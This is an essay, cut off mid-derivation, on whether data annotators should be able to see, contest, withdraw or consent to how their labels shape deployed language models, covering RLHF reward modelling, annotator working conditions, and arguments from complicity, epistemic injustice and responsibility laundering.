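# Should annotators see and contest how their judgments shaped a deployed model?

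## What happens to an annotator's judgment, and what is the annotator told?

Data annotation is the work of attaching human judgments to data so that a machine-learning model can learn from them. An annotator may outline a scratch on a photographed car door, mark a comment as abusive, or choose the better of two chatbot replies. Each recorded judgment is a label. The requester is the organisation that commissions the labels and trains the model. It usually works through a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages the annotators. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from raw text. Much of how they respond, such as what they refuse and how warmly they write, comes from later training in which people's labels have played a large part.

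Annotators rarely find out how their labels affected the model. Whether they should be able to find out and object is partly a moral question and partly a technical one, because a label passes through several people and computations before any user sees the result.

### From a choice on a screen to a released model

Before an annotator chooses between two answers to a user's question, the requester and vendor have already shaped that choice by agreeing on instructions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes these instructions as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) investigates an OpenAI programme in which hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers. It quotes from a guide that describes an excellent response as one that understands what the user wants, helps accurately, and has a style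 that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to be asking for, and then rates and critiques a set of generated answers. So the annotator is reporting, at least in part, which answer best fits the requester's idea of a good one. Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional annotators follow such instructions or their own values.

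Some early projects offered annotators an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. Lambert notes that their engineers still reduced each answer to a binary signal before training, so a slight preference for A counted the same as a strong one.

Some firms then check the labels. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) reports several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two image-labeling firms, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. In Buenos Aires, reviewers confirmed or corrected the labels other workers had made. In Sofia, a project manager looked over the annotated pictures daily and, when annotators visibly diverged, called them into the office for what the firm's founder named "alignment meetings". The founder said the aim was to standardise how everyone understood the images. A label that comes out of this process may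 no longer be entirely the annotator's own. Anthropic, by contrast, did not filter its early crowdworkers by agreement or other direct measures of label quality, by its own account, which is quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI laboratories describe this work.

Many labels never influence a deployed model. In Lambert's account, a typical contract for preference data lasts about six weeks. The vendor delivers a batch each week, and the requester expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. Labels also become less useful as models change, because comparisons work best when the answers come from the same family of models that the requester is about to train. Lambert thinks requesters probably spend millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model. The true answer for some annotators who ask what their labels did is therefore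 that the labels had no effect.

### The reward model

The labels that remain go into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people's comparisons favour. Lambert describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Engineers first train a language model on good examples of questions and answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. They then train another model, the reward model, on the annotators' comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. Finally, the main model generates many answers to a range of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the main model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Annotators take no part in this last stage, because the reward model scores the answers in place of them all.

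The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers to a given prompt. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

In words, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores, and the logistic function σ turns that difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. A lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices annotators actually made become as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of

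−log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer)).

This amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no probability, so a score has no meaning on its own. The formula also gives a label more influence when it contradicts the current scores than when it confirms them. If A leads B by two points, another vote for A widens the gap with a weight of 0.12 (1 − 0.88), while a vote for B narrows it with a weight of 0.88.

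That sum aggregates many annotators' labels into one training signal. Suppose ten annotators compare A with B and seven choose A. Taken alone, these ten labels fit best when σ of the gap equals 0.7, which puts A ahead by ln(7/3), or about 0.85 points. The three dissenters have narrowed the gap, but A still scores higher, and the main model will learn to favour answers like A. If the requester takes a majority vote first and trains only on the winner, the dissent no longer narrows the gap. Either way, each answer gets one score, which doesn't record whether the three misread the question or wanted something different from a chatbot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments made under instructions, cultural context and time pressure rather than ground truth, and notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

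*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out the standard approach, which treats labels as samples from a population's preferences. The formula has no term for who the annotator was, which matters to anyone who hopes to trace a label. Because a reward model scores all text with the same parameters, a label on one pair of answers also shifts the scores of answers the annotator never saw.

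RLHF is now only one part of the training that turns a raw language model into a product. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the main model directly on the pairs of answers. Most leading recipes also include reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. When performance stops improving, the requester tests the model and releases it. By then, the annotator's preference for A has become a small change in the model's odds of producing certain words.

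### How much of this do people still do?

AI systems now make many of the comparisons that annotators used to make. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges which of two answers better fits a written principle, and its judgments replace human labels. Since late 2024, developers have also widely used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. A language model often drafts the rubric, and a language model then grades answers against it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, whereas AI feedback is consistent but has biases that run through the whole dataset. Some of the research he reviews finds that sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model gives the best results. He thinks the cheaper methods have not completely replaced human data, and he adds that the balance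 between the two in the latest models is unknown.

The scale of human work at the largest laboratories supports him. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, or about 2,700 each on average. In a passage reproduced by the policy database ConductAtlas, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists such workers' tasks as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke the model into bad behaviour.

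Rubrics have also changed how labels are used. In *PRISM* (2026), a research project on recovering a model's instructions from its internal activity, annotators labeled records so that the researchers could calibrate a rubric and the AI judge that applied it. Such a label adjusts the judge rather than training a model directly, so its effect may be wider than that of a single comparison and even harder to see.

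### Who annotators are

Outlier, a platform owned by the vendor Scale AI, has 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026). *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (Silva, 2026), a study for the Dutch research group SOMO, used public records to count at least 30 intermediaries that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some are outsourcing firms that employ or contract their workers. Others are crowdwork platforms that pay by the task, and only if the client accepts the result.

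Per-task work has drawn heavily on places in economic trouble. Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, interviews a sociologist whose book follows the Venezuelans who became some of the industry's most important data workers as their country collapsed. Conditions can also be poor in rich countries. Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States in 2025 and interviewed 15 in depth for the union's report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and a quarter relied on public assistance.

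Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the other end of the market, where people with credentials, including coders, legal experts, investment bankers and journalists, train models through platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. But Posada argues that gig-style terms have now spread to doctors and lawyers, and Bianet finds that even the best-paid annotators are expendable.

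The makeup of the annotator pool affects what the model learns to prefer. *Decoding Alignment* reports that Anthropic's early crowdworkers all lived in the United States, about 68% were White, around 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's education. The "human preferences" that laboratories wrote about in that period were the preferences of groups like this one.

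### What annotators are told

Annotators at the firms that Miceli and colleagues visited in 2019 were often told very little. On one project in Sofia, they drew polygons around damage in photographs of cars for a Spanish client. The team did not know where the pictures came from or exactly what they were for. The founder believed that the client was building a tool for insurers. The project manager, who briefed the annotators and reviewed their work, did not know and had not asked, because the client's instructions contained all the team needed. At one of the firms, evidently the one in Sofia, the founder could relate the terms "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence" to the work, but none of the annotators interviewed could.

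Language barriers may partly explain that finding. The Sofia firm worked exclusively with refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and the interviews were in English, which the researchers say most of the annotators spoke at a low to medium level. The finding also predates ChatGPT. In the 2025 survey of American workers, 52% believed that they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% that they were training it to replace their own. These workers clearly knew that they were working on AI, but they could have formed beliefs about its purpose even if the requester told them nothing. How to do the work can be unclear too, since 87% said that they regularly received tasks for which they had no adequate training. The survey covered only 160 people and was run by a union and its ally, so we can't generalize from it to the whole workforce, though its results agree with other reports.

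Annotators often aren't told the client's name. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* draws on a 2023 investigation by The Verge, which found Kenyan annotators working on Remotasks who did not know that Scale AI owned the platform. Their projects had names like "Crab Generation" and "Pillbox Bratwurst". They sorted dialogue or picked out pedestrians in a video without knowing what the finished system would do, or whether a military client or a later buyer might use it. The public knows little more. Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used.

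Confidentiality agreements maintain this arrangement. Vendors warn annotators against revealing much about their work, according to Privacy International. The American survey's organisers want workers to be able to act together without fear of breaching restrictive agreements. Amazon recommends labeling vendors to its cloud customers and says in its promotional materials that it checks whether the vendors' employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Silva found no sign that Amazon checks those employees' labour conditions.

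A code name does not always hide the product from annotators. The Project Lily worker whom Cox quotes knew that the conversations came from ChatGPT. But knowing the product does not tell annotators what their own ratings changed in it. Meanwhile, companies collect a good deal of information about annotators. In October 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed complaints against Scale AI over how Outlier tracks its workers, Euronews reported.

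### Why requesters say so little

Commercial secrecy is the most obvious reason. The company behind the car-damage project asked Miceli and colleagues not to publish its label categories, which it regarded as a strategic advantage. Instructions for a chatbot are at least as revealing, since they set out what the requester wants its next model to do. Lambert reports that the industry often sees human data as a major technical advantage. When Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, Google quickly cut its ties with the vendor, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about Google's strategy, priorities and data. Google's business with Scale AI was reportedly worth $150 million.

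Annotators already read the instructions, which are the sensitive part, so telling them that their labels trained a reward model for a customer-service chatbot would give a competitor little more. But a vendor with hundreds of thousands of workers cannot expect anything it tells all of them to stay private, and a detailed account of which labels improved which behaviour would interest any rival.

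Requesters can also defend withholding a task's purpose on the grounds of label quality. An annotator who knows what result the requester hopes for may drift towards it, which is why experimenters often don't tell subjects what they expect to find. The nearest evidence on how task designers think about this is *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 23 designers in universities and industry. Many saw a trade-off between disclosure and data quality, but they were discussing whether to warn annotators about violent or distressing material, not whether to tell them the purpose. Designers relied on their own sense of what would upset people, communicated risks in widely different ways, and often inferred harm only from indirect signals after workers had finished. Their organisations encouraged ethical gestures but seldom held anyone to account. The interviews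 show that many designers expect disclosure to reduce data quality, but not whether it does.

Some projects have been open with annotators without apparent difficulty. The *PRISM* researchers told their annotators exactly what the labels would calibrate. For *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), nine student volunteers labeled text for a project on how AI treats autistic people. The researchers explained the whole research process beforehand, held an orientation session on the content, and let the volunteers leave at any point. These were small academic teams whose annotators were colleagues or students, and they had no client to protect, so they show only that disclosure is possible. A policy change at one vendor could not make commercial annotation this open. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes a general pattern in which annotators have little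 control over the process and receive data without its context.

### Seeing, contesting, withdrawing, consenting

An annotator could want any of four powers beyond this. Seeing means learning what one's labels are for and how they affected a model. Contesting means formally objecting, with someone obliged to answer, to the record of a label, the way the requester combined it with others, the instructions, or the label's effect on the model. Withdrawing means removing one's labels from future use, from a dataset or from a trained model. Consenting means agreeing to or refusing a use before it happens.

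Each can exist without the others. A requester could send every annotator a monthly account of what the labels had changed but give them nobody to complain to. The annotators in Sofia could informally take questions about a scratch or a dent to their project manager, but neither he nor they knew what the labels were for. A vendor could delete a departing worker's labels on request and never say where they had been used. A worker who ticks a box when joining a platform has consented, on paper, to uses they may never see, challenge or undo.

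An annotator can have one power without having a related one. The student volunteers were free to withdraw from the study, but that doesn't establish whether they could also remove labels they had already given. *PRISM*'s annotators knew the purpose of their labels, but they did the work as part of their regular duties, so they were in a weaker position to refuse it than volunteers would be.

The requester also has to do different things to support each power. Consent requires a description of the use in advance, and contestation requires someone with the authority to change something. To show annotators what effect their labels had, or to remove those labels later, the requester must keep a record of who gave which label. *PRISM*'s released data identify no individual annotator, which protects annotators' privacy but also means that nobody working from the released data could tell an annotator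 what their labels had done.

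## On what grounds could annotators claim a say?

Each of these four powers would burden the requester in some way, so an annotator who claims one needs a reason why the requester owes it. For example, a user might type a racial slur into a chatbot, which repeats it in its answer. One annotator, Ruth, marks the answer harmful, and a second marks it acceptable. The two meet to settle the difference, and the dataset records "acceptable".

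Ruth is fictional, but her situation is realistic. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal. She spoke to ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a vendor whose staff rate the output of Google's AI products. One rater, Rachael Sawyer, said that since February 2025 Google's model had been allowed to repeat a slur if the user had used it first. Another said raters who disagreed had to hold consensus meetings, in which "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Google said its hate speech policies had not changed.

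### Three roles an annotator might have

Whether Ruth has a complaint depends partly on what the requester wanted from her. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators' judgments: extension, evidence and authority. He uses them to work out how requesters should choose annotators, write instructions and combine labels. He does not ask what annotators should be able to see or contest, so the conclusions about Ruth below are inferences from his account.

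In the extension role, annotators stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case. The annotator should answer as she thinks the designers would, and the designers have no reason to keep an answer they disagree with. OpenAI's InstructGPT team described its work this way, writing that it was aligning the model to the researchers' own preferences. The researchers answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and when selecting annotators they used a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own answers.

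If this is Ruth's job, her own opinion of slurs doesn't matter. She still needs to see the policy and some of the reasoning behind it, because she can't imitate judgments that nobody has explained to her. Her one good complaint would be that the designers would have called the answer harmful. On this account, only the designers may overrule her. If the other annotator prevailed in the meeting by being louder, the requester has paid for a label that may misstate the requester's own view. So Ruth could reasonably appeal to the designers about how the rules apply, but the extension role gives her no ground for objecting to the rules themselves.

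In the evidence role, annotators tell designers something they don't know. This may be a fact, such as whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a drug, or what some community believes or prefers. Designers who ignore such evidence act irrationally. Coyne places Anthropic's early work in this role because the company let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. However, he thinks discussing hard cases with them on Slack made their judgment less independent.

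One of Coyne's examples is close to Ruth's case. He asks whether it is offensive for a chatbot to reproduce offensive words from popular music, and treats this as a question about community standards. On that view Ruth is answering something like a survey, and the consensus meeting has corrupted the result. If three people in ten find the answer offensive, the requester should record that proportion instead of arguing the three out of their view. Ruth could insist that her label be counted unaltered, but not that the chatbot stop repeating slurs, since most people surveyed might disagree with her. On a factual question her reasons would matter more than her vote, so the requester would be wise to give her somewhere to state them. But although a requester who ignores good evidence is foolish, it takes a further argument to show that it has wronged the person who offered it.

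In the authority role, annotators decide what the system should do. Their decision gives the designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, even when the designers disagree or the annotators are wrong. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". His examples include jury learning, in which a developer chooses which groups of annotators determine a system's verdict, and in what proportions. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, reports that changing the make-up of the jury altered 14% of verdicts on toxic comments.

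Annotators with authority over a model would need both to see and to contest how their judgments were used. A legislature that never learned whether its votes had taken effect would have no real authority, so annotators would need to see the outcome and be able to check the count. Ruth could object if the designers had replaced the group's decision with their own, but not if the group had outvoted her. These powers would belong mainly to the group, because Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has any authority just by being an annotator. The group must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the company must probably have agreed to accept its decisions. Commercial annotators rarely work under either condition.

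### Which role does Ruth have?

Ruth may be unable to tell whether she is meant to apply someone else's standard or her own. InstructGPT's annotators were asked to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that "harmless" could mean harmless by company policy, by the annotator's own lights or by the standards of a community. He suspects that this confusion partly explains why annotators so often disagree. Better wording would remove much of it. An annotator asked "Which best fits company policy?" can tell that she should imitate the company's judgment, while one asked "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" can tell that she should decide for herself. Whatever her role, Ruth has a reasonable claim to know which of these questions she is answering, and a requester could tell her without revealing anything about how it trains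 its models.

In practice, pay often leads annotators to apply someone else's judgment instead of their own, however they are described in public. Munir and colleagues describe workers who suppress their own views and guess what the requester wants, because a wrong answer may go unpaid. Miceli and colleagues found the same habit at the image-labeling firms they visited, where the main consideration was "what would the client want?" rather than what the data contained.

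Coyne thinks the right role varies with the question. He assigns a chatbot's tone mostly to the designers and factual accuracy to people with relevant knowledge. He would give political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, to a representative body. A company might therefore be entitled to overrule Ruth on whether a reply is too cheerful, but mistaken to overrule her in the same way about a slur. He rules out combining authority with extension, because a company that selects annotators for agreeing with it and corrects them when they don't removes the independence their authority would rest on.

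### Shifting responsibility while keeping control

A company may still have a motive to claim both, because presenting its annotators as experts or as representatives of the public lets it say it had good reason not to interfere with their judgments. But if it also wrote the rules, picked people who agreed with them and corrected the rest, it made the decisions itself while some of the blame appeared to shift to the annotators. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering".

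He adapts the idea from Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. They imagine the chair of a university department who wants to abolish a subject. She appoints a committee of people who she knows will abolish it, and then tells her angry colleagues that the committee decided. On their definition, someone launders her agency when five things are true:

1. She is morally responsible for some matter.
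2. She ensures that another person or process plays a causal part in it.
3. She credits that person or process with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. She thereby obscures the extent of her own causal part.
5. As a result, she fails to account adequately for what happens.

The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the chair expects the same result but appoints a committee because she believes departments should govern themselves, she has to explain only her decision to appoint it.

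Suppose a newspaper asks why the chatbot repeats slurs, and the company replies that human reviewers found such answers acceptable. The company is responsible for the chatbot, and the reviewers did contribute. But "human reviewers" suggests independent judgment, and a reader would not guess that a company guideline required that verdict. All five conditions hold. The company's reply counts Ruth among the people who approved the answer, although she judged it harmful.

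Coyne describes laundering as a risk and does not accuse a particular company of it. InstructGPT's researchers were candid about whose preferences they used. Google's statement to the Guardian played down the raters' part instead of hiding behind it, describing their scores as one of many data points, which "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

Annotators who could see how a requester recorded and described their work would be well placed to expose a false account. A right to contest is less certain to help, because a company could use it as cover, answering every scandal by saying that its annotators had their chance to object. Coyne sees it as an advantage of the extension role that responsibility stays with the developer. A contestation process would avoid the problem only if the person hearing the objection could change the outcome and the company were open about who that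 person was.

### The case against a say

There are good reasons to give annotators no say at all. Workers seldom control what they help to make. A typesetter who dislikes a novel can't rewrite it, and a paid adviser has no grievance just because the client ignored the advice. Coyne accepts that companies have property rights in their chatbots, a reputation that depends on what the chatbots say, and perhaps an interest in free speech. Ruth took the job knowing that someone else would decide what to do with her answers.

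GlobalLogic's raters are mostly in the United States and work in English, and most of its first hires for the role were teachers. If this unelected group could block answers, it would impose its standards on an enormous number of people who had never heard of it. The executives who now decide are also unelected, but regulators, courts and customers can at least hold a company to account.

Users and other affected people have more at stake than annotators do. They include the people the slur insults, and teachers or historians who need the chatbot to quote abusive language accurately. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, another of the GlobalLogic raters, had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, although she was not an expert. She told Bansal that she pictured someone who had just been diagnosed searching for the text she was editing. If either of them has a claim over that text, the patient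 surely does.

Finally, one label may make no detectable difference. If a person's claim comes from having contributed, a negligible contribution should support only a negligible claim. The usual comparison with voting doesn't strengthen that claim. One ballot almost never decides an election, but citizens have a right to vote because they have to live under the result, whereas Ruth never has to use the chatbot. Most of the raters Bansal interviewed said they avoided chatbots or blocked AI summaries in their own searches.

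Together these objections defeat any claim by a single annotator to decide what the chatbot does, but they are much weaker against more modest powers. Telling Ruth what her work is for takes nothing from users, and recording her objection does not impose it on them. Recording it might even help users, because annotators see bad answers early. One rater told Bansal that the people who had worked on the model "weren't really that surprised" when Google's AI Overviews suggested putting glue on pizza in 2024. But this argument rests on users' interests, so it does not show that anyone owes Ruth anything, and it would no longer hold if Google found a better way to catch mistakes.

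### Responsibility for what one helps to make

A person who may share the blame for a product has an obvious interest in knowing what it does. The central principle of Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000) is that someone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for what the participants do together, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer 2018, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*). This conflicts with the familiar ideas that people answer only for harms their own acts made a difference to, and only for events they control. In the chapter *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz counts everyone who took part in the bombing of Dresden as implicated in the firestorm. If Kutz is right, making only a small contribution does not excuse Ruth.

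However, being answerable for something does not by itself give a person a say in it. A getaway driver is answerable for a bank robbery, but this doesn't entitle him to help decide how the gang runs it, and he ought to withdraw. Similarly, complicity gives an annotator a reason to find out what the work is for and to refuse it if the purpose is bad. It also gives her a complaint against a requester who hides the purpose, because hiding it makes it harder for her to avoid a wrong she would have wanted no part in.

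Someone who objects to a project but keeps working on it may still be complicit. Pauer-Studer recounts Kutz's case of an engineer who has reason to believe that the control modules he designs are used in land mines. The engineer is sceptical of his company's aims, but Kutz holds him complicit because he keeps working with it. Kutz also describes Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose laboratory is funded by the US Defense Department. She protests that she only works in the lab, and Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. By this reasoning, Ruth's complaint about one answer would not clear her of complicity if she knowingly went on helping to build a seriously harmful product.

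Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too heavily on what people can believe about themselves, because some people are very good at self-deception. She would instead ask whether a person's description of her job is coherent, given the rules that define it. A basketball player can commit a foul and still be a basketball player, but cannot reject the basic rules of the game and remain one. Suppose Ruth believes she protects users from abuse. If her job is to apply a policy that lets the chatbot repeat abuse, that description is doubtful, however sincerely she believes it. She can't check her description without knowing the policy and its purpose.

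Annotators can hardly intend a purpose that nobody has told them, as with the team in Sofia who outlined scratches on cars. Kutz makes a separate case of people who help with a wrong without intending to promote it, and Rubel and colleagues hold that moral responsibility requires some access to the relevant facts. Annotators may therefore bear less blame if the requester didn't tell them the purpose, though that is little comfort to someone who discovers years later that she helped to build a weapon.

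The argument from complicity therefore supports letting annotators see the purpose of the work before they start, so that they can consent or refuse. It does not require telling Ruth the size of her own effect, because the size does not matter on Kutz's principle. Under this argument, annotators whose work goes into a harmless product gain only the chance to find out that it is harmless.

Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes a student project whose members heard from Turkopticon, a worker-run organisation, about a worker who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide without guidance or informed consent. Annotation is the main source of income for some annotators, so they often feel unable to choose another project. This weakens the reply that Ruth can always leave. Munir and colleagues recommend a right to refuse projects without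 losing ratings or future work, which would make annotators freer to say no.

### Meaningful work

Karl Marx argued in the 1840s that workers under capitalism become alienated from what they make, because it belongs to someone else and becomes an outside power over them. Annotation fits this description well. Requesters treat defining the categories as high-value work and applying them as low-skill work. *Reimagining Data Work* lists a lack of feedback channels among the things that keep these two kinds of work separate. In the participatory workshops it reports on, people instead discussed the annotation together and taught one another.

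But workers may miss other things more than feedback. One GlobalLogic rater enjoyed learning how Gemini worked and helping successive versions give better answers. Her enthusiasm faded when managers cut the time for each task from 30 minutes to 15. Jackson-Artis said that a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". More time would probably have helped either of them more than a report on their influence. Many labels also never reach a deployed model, so some annotators would learn from an honest report that their work had no influence on one.

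Alienation is a good reason for requesters to explain a task's purpose and let annotators help write the guidelines, as Munir and colleagues propose. Annotators could then see what their work is for and contest the instructions. But of the four arguments, alienation gives annotators the weakest claim against an unwilling requester. Many jobs are dull and remote from their results, and few people think an employer wrongs someone just by offering one.

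### Being wronged as a knower

In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) explains how ignoring good evidence can wrong the person who gave it. This happens when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. In her opening example, from the film of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects Ripley of murder, but her fiancé's father dismisses her with a remark about female intuition. He misses the truth and also wrongs her in her capacity as a knower.

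Fricker excludes from testimonial injustice both innocent mistakes about a speaker's credibility and careless ones that don't stem from prejudice. She imagines an ethicist who discounts a man's views on moral philosophy because a sloppy web search led her to take him for a medic. Fricker thinks the ethicist has been stupid but has not done him a testimonial injustice.

Whether Ruth has suffered one therefore depends on why she lost. She has if the other annotator disregarded her because of her accent, or if a reviewer assumed that crowdworkers from her country don't understand English insults. She probably hasn't if a reviewer wrongly thought that she had skipped the latest guidelines, and she hasn't if she lost over a simple disagreement about policy. The hardest case is an automatic majority vote, in which nobody judges her credibility.

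Munir and colleagues regard majority voting as a major source of discrimination, because it treats minority views as noise. One study they review found that people flag hate speech more readily when it attacks their own race. If Ruth belongs to the group that the slur insults, she may know something that the majority doesn't. Discarding her label would then lose information, but it would be a testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense only if prejudice were the reason.

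Other philosophers have proposed wider concepts. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) lists several, including epistemic objectification, which means treating someone as a mere source of information and ignoring their perspective, reasons and standing. Another is epistemic appropriation, in which powerful people take knowledge from a marginalised community that doesn't receive the credit or benefits. Both concepts fit annotation easily, but they are perhaps too broad, since an opinion pollster also records answers without reasons and seems to wrong nobody. The charge of wrongdoing is more convincing when a requester recruits people for what they know from experience and then gives them no way to explain an answer it rejects.

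This argument supports letting Ruth contest a decision by giving her reasons to someone who must weigh them on their merits. It also supports letting her see what happened to her label, because she can't detect a prejudiced decision if she never learns that anyone changed it. Neither claim depends on how much her label changed the model. But the argument doesn't give her a right to win, because Fricker's rule is that hearers should match credibility to the evidence, and sometimes the evidence is poor. One of Bansal's interviewees had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, subjects of which he said he had "no knowledge".

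Annotators can help others judge how much weight their judgments deserve. When *Label from Somewhere* (2026) prompted annotators to reflect on their own standpoint, some volunteered that they lacked first-hand understanding of disability or found it hard to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities. A requester could use such statements to interpret a disputed label. But the reflection took effort. Some participants struggled to put an intuition into words, and some returned to painful memories, so a requester that wants reasons should expect to pay for the time.

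### Respect for a person's own judgment

A company may overrule Ruth and let its chatbot repeat slurs, but that does not entitle it to make her say she finds them harmless. An editor may likewise rewrite a journalist's article against her wishes, but the journalist can then ask to have her name taken off it. Ruth has no byline to remove, and the company can now cite the consensus meeting as evidence that she agreed when she did not.

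A simple remedy would be for the requester to keep Ruth's "harmful" beside a final "acceptable under current policy", with a note of who made the change. The requester would still control the product. This record would matter most when the instructions asked for Ruth's own view. If they asked only what the policy permits, a label of "acceptable" doesn't express her opinion, and changing it misrepresents only how she read the policy.

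Respect for Ruth's judgment also favours giving her a reason. In December 2024, Google added a clause to its prohibited-use policy allowing exceptions where substantial public benefits, for example in education or art, outweigh the harms. Bansal notes that raters may not have that context. A sentence of explanation might have changed Ruth's mind, or let her point out that the answer in front of her had nothing to do with education or art. The argument supports letting her contest the record and the instructions. It also supports consent, in the limited sense that she should be able to decline a task that requires her to endorse something she rejects.

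Withdrawal is the hardest of the four powers to defend on these grounds. If someone has falsified Ruth's label, she needs a correction, and deleting the label would erase the evidence that she objected. The best case for withdrawal rests on complicity. If a requester later used her labels for something she would have refused, keeping them out of further training would end her participation in it. Removing them from an existing model is harder to justify, especially if the model would behave the same without them.

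## Can one annotator's effect on a model be measured?

To find out whether the chatbot would behave the same without Ruth's labels, the requester could train it twice, once with them and once without, and compare the results. The difference is Ruth's influence. For a single training example, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define it as

influence = m(model trained on all the data) − m(model trained without the example),

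where m is any measurement of the finished model, such as how often it repeats a slur. Leaving out all of Ruth's labels at once gives her influence as a person. The choice of m matters, because her labels may change how the model handles slurs and do nothing to its answers about cooking.

### Ten votes among a hundred, or among ten thousand

Suppose a requester has 100 comparisons between a brief style of answer, A, and a chatty style, B, and 60 of them favour A. If the reward model learns one score for each style, the best fit gives A a 0.60 probability of winning. One annotator, Ruth, made ten of the comparisons and chose A each time. Without hers, A wins 50 of 90 and the fitted probability falls to about 0.556, so her influence is about 4.4 percentage points.

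Now suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, split the same way. Removing Ruth's ten votes leaves A with 5,990 out of 9,990, or about 0.5996. She has done the same work, but her influence is about a hundredth of what it was.

Ruth's effect also depends on how evenly the other annotators are divided. If the hundred votes had split 51 to 49, removing her ten would have left A with 41 out of 90, and the model would have learned to favour B instead. Measuring her effect by removing her votes also assumes that nobody would have taken her place. If she had turned down the job, the vendor would probably have given it to someone else. If that person had voted the same way, the model would have been identical, but this method would still attribute 4.4 points to Ruth.

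### Why requesters can't simply retrain

A requester with 50,000 annotators would need 50,000 extra training runs to do this for each. Even that would not be enough, because training usually processes the data in a random order and starts some or all of the model's parameters at random values. Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress that training twice on identical data will generally produce two different models. If those two differ by more than the 0.0004 that Ruth contributed, a single comparison with and without her labels cannot measure her effect.

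The remedy is to repeat the comparison many times and average the results, which takes a lot of computing. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 passages from a set of 1,024. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained a small GPT-2 language model on the full set and 50 more with a different passage missing from each. This took 2,550 training runs. Doing the same for all 1,024 passages would have taken 51,250.

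An average can also miss part of a data point's effect. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from one run to the next.

Besides, Ruth may want to know what her labels did to the model people are using, not what they do to a typical one. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) hold every random choice fixed, so that two training runs differ only in their data. Ruth's influence then has an exact value, though it may partly reflect chance, since a different data order could have produced a different value.

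### The influence function

Statisticians have a way to estimate influence without retraining. Let θ stand for the reward model's parameters, L(θ) for its average loss over n labels, and ℓ(θ) for the loss on one of Ruth's labels. Give her label a little extra weight, ε. The trained parameters now minimise L(θ) + ε ℓ(θ), and at a minimum the slope is zero:

∇L(θ) + ε ∇ℓ(θ) = 0.

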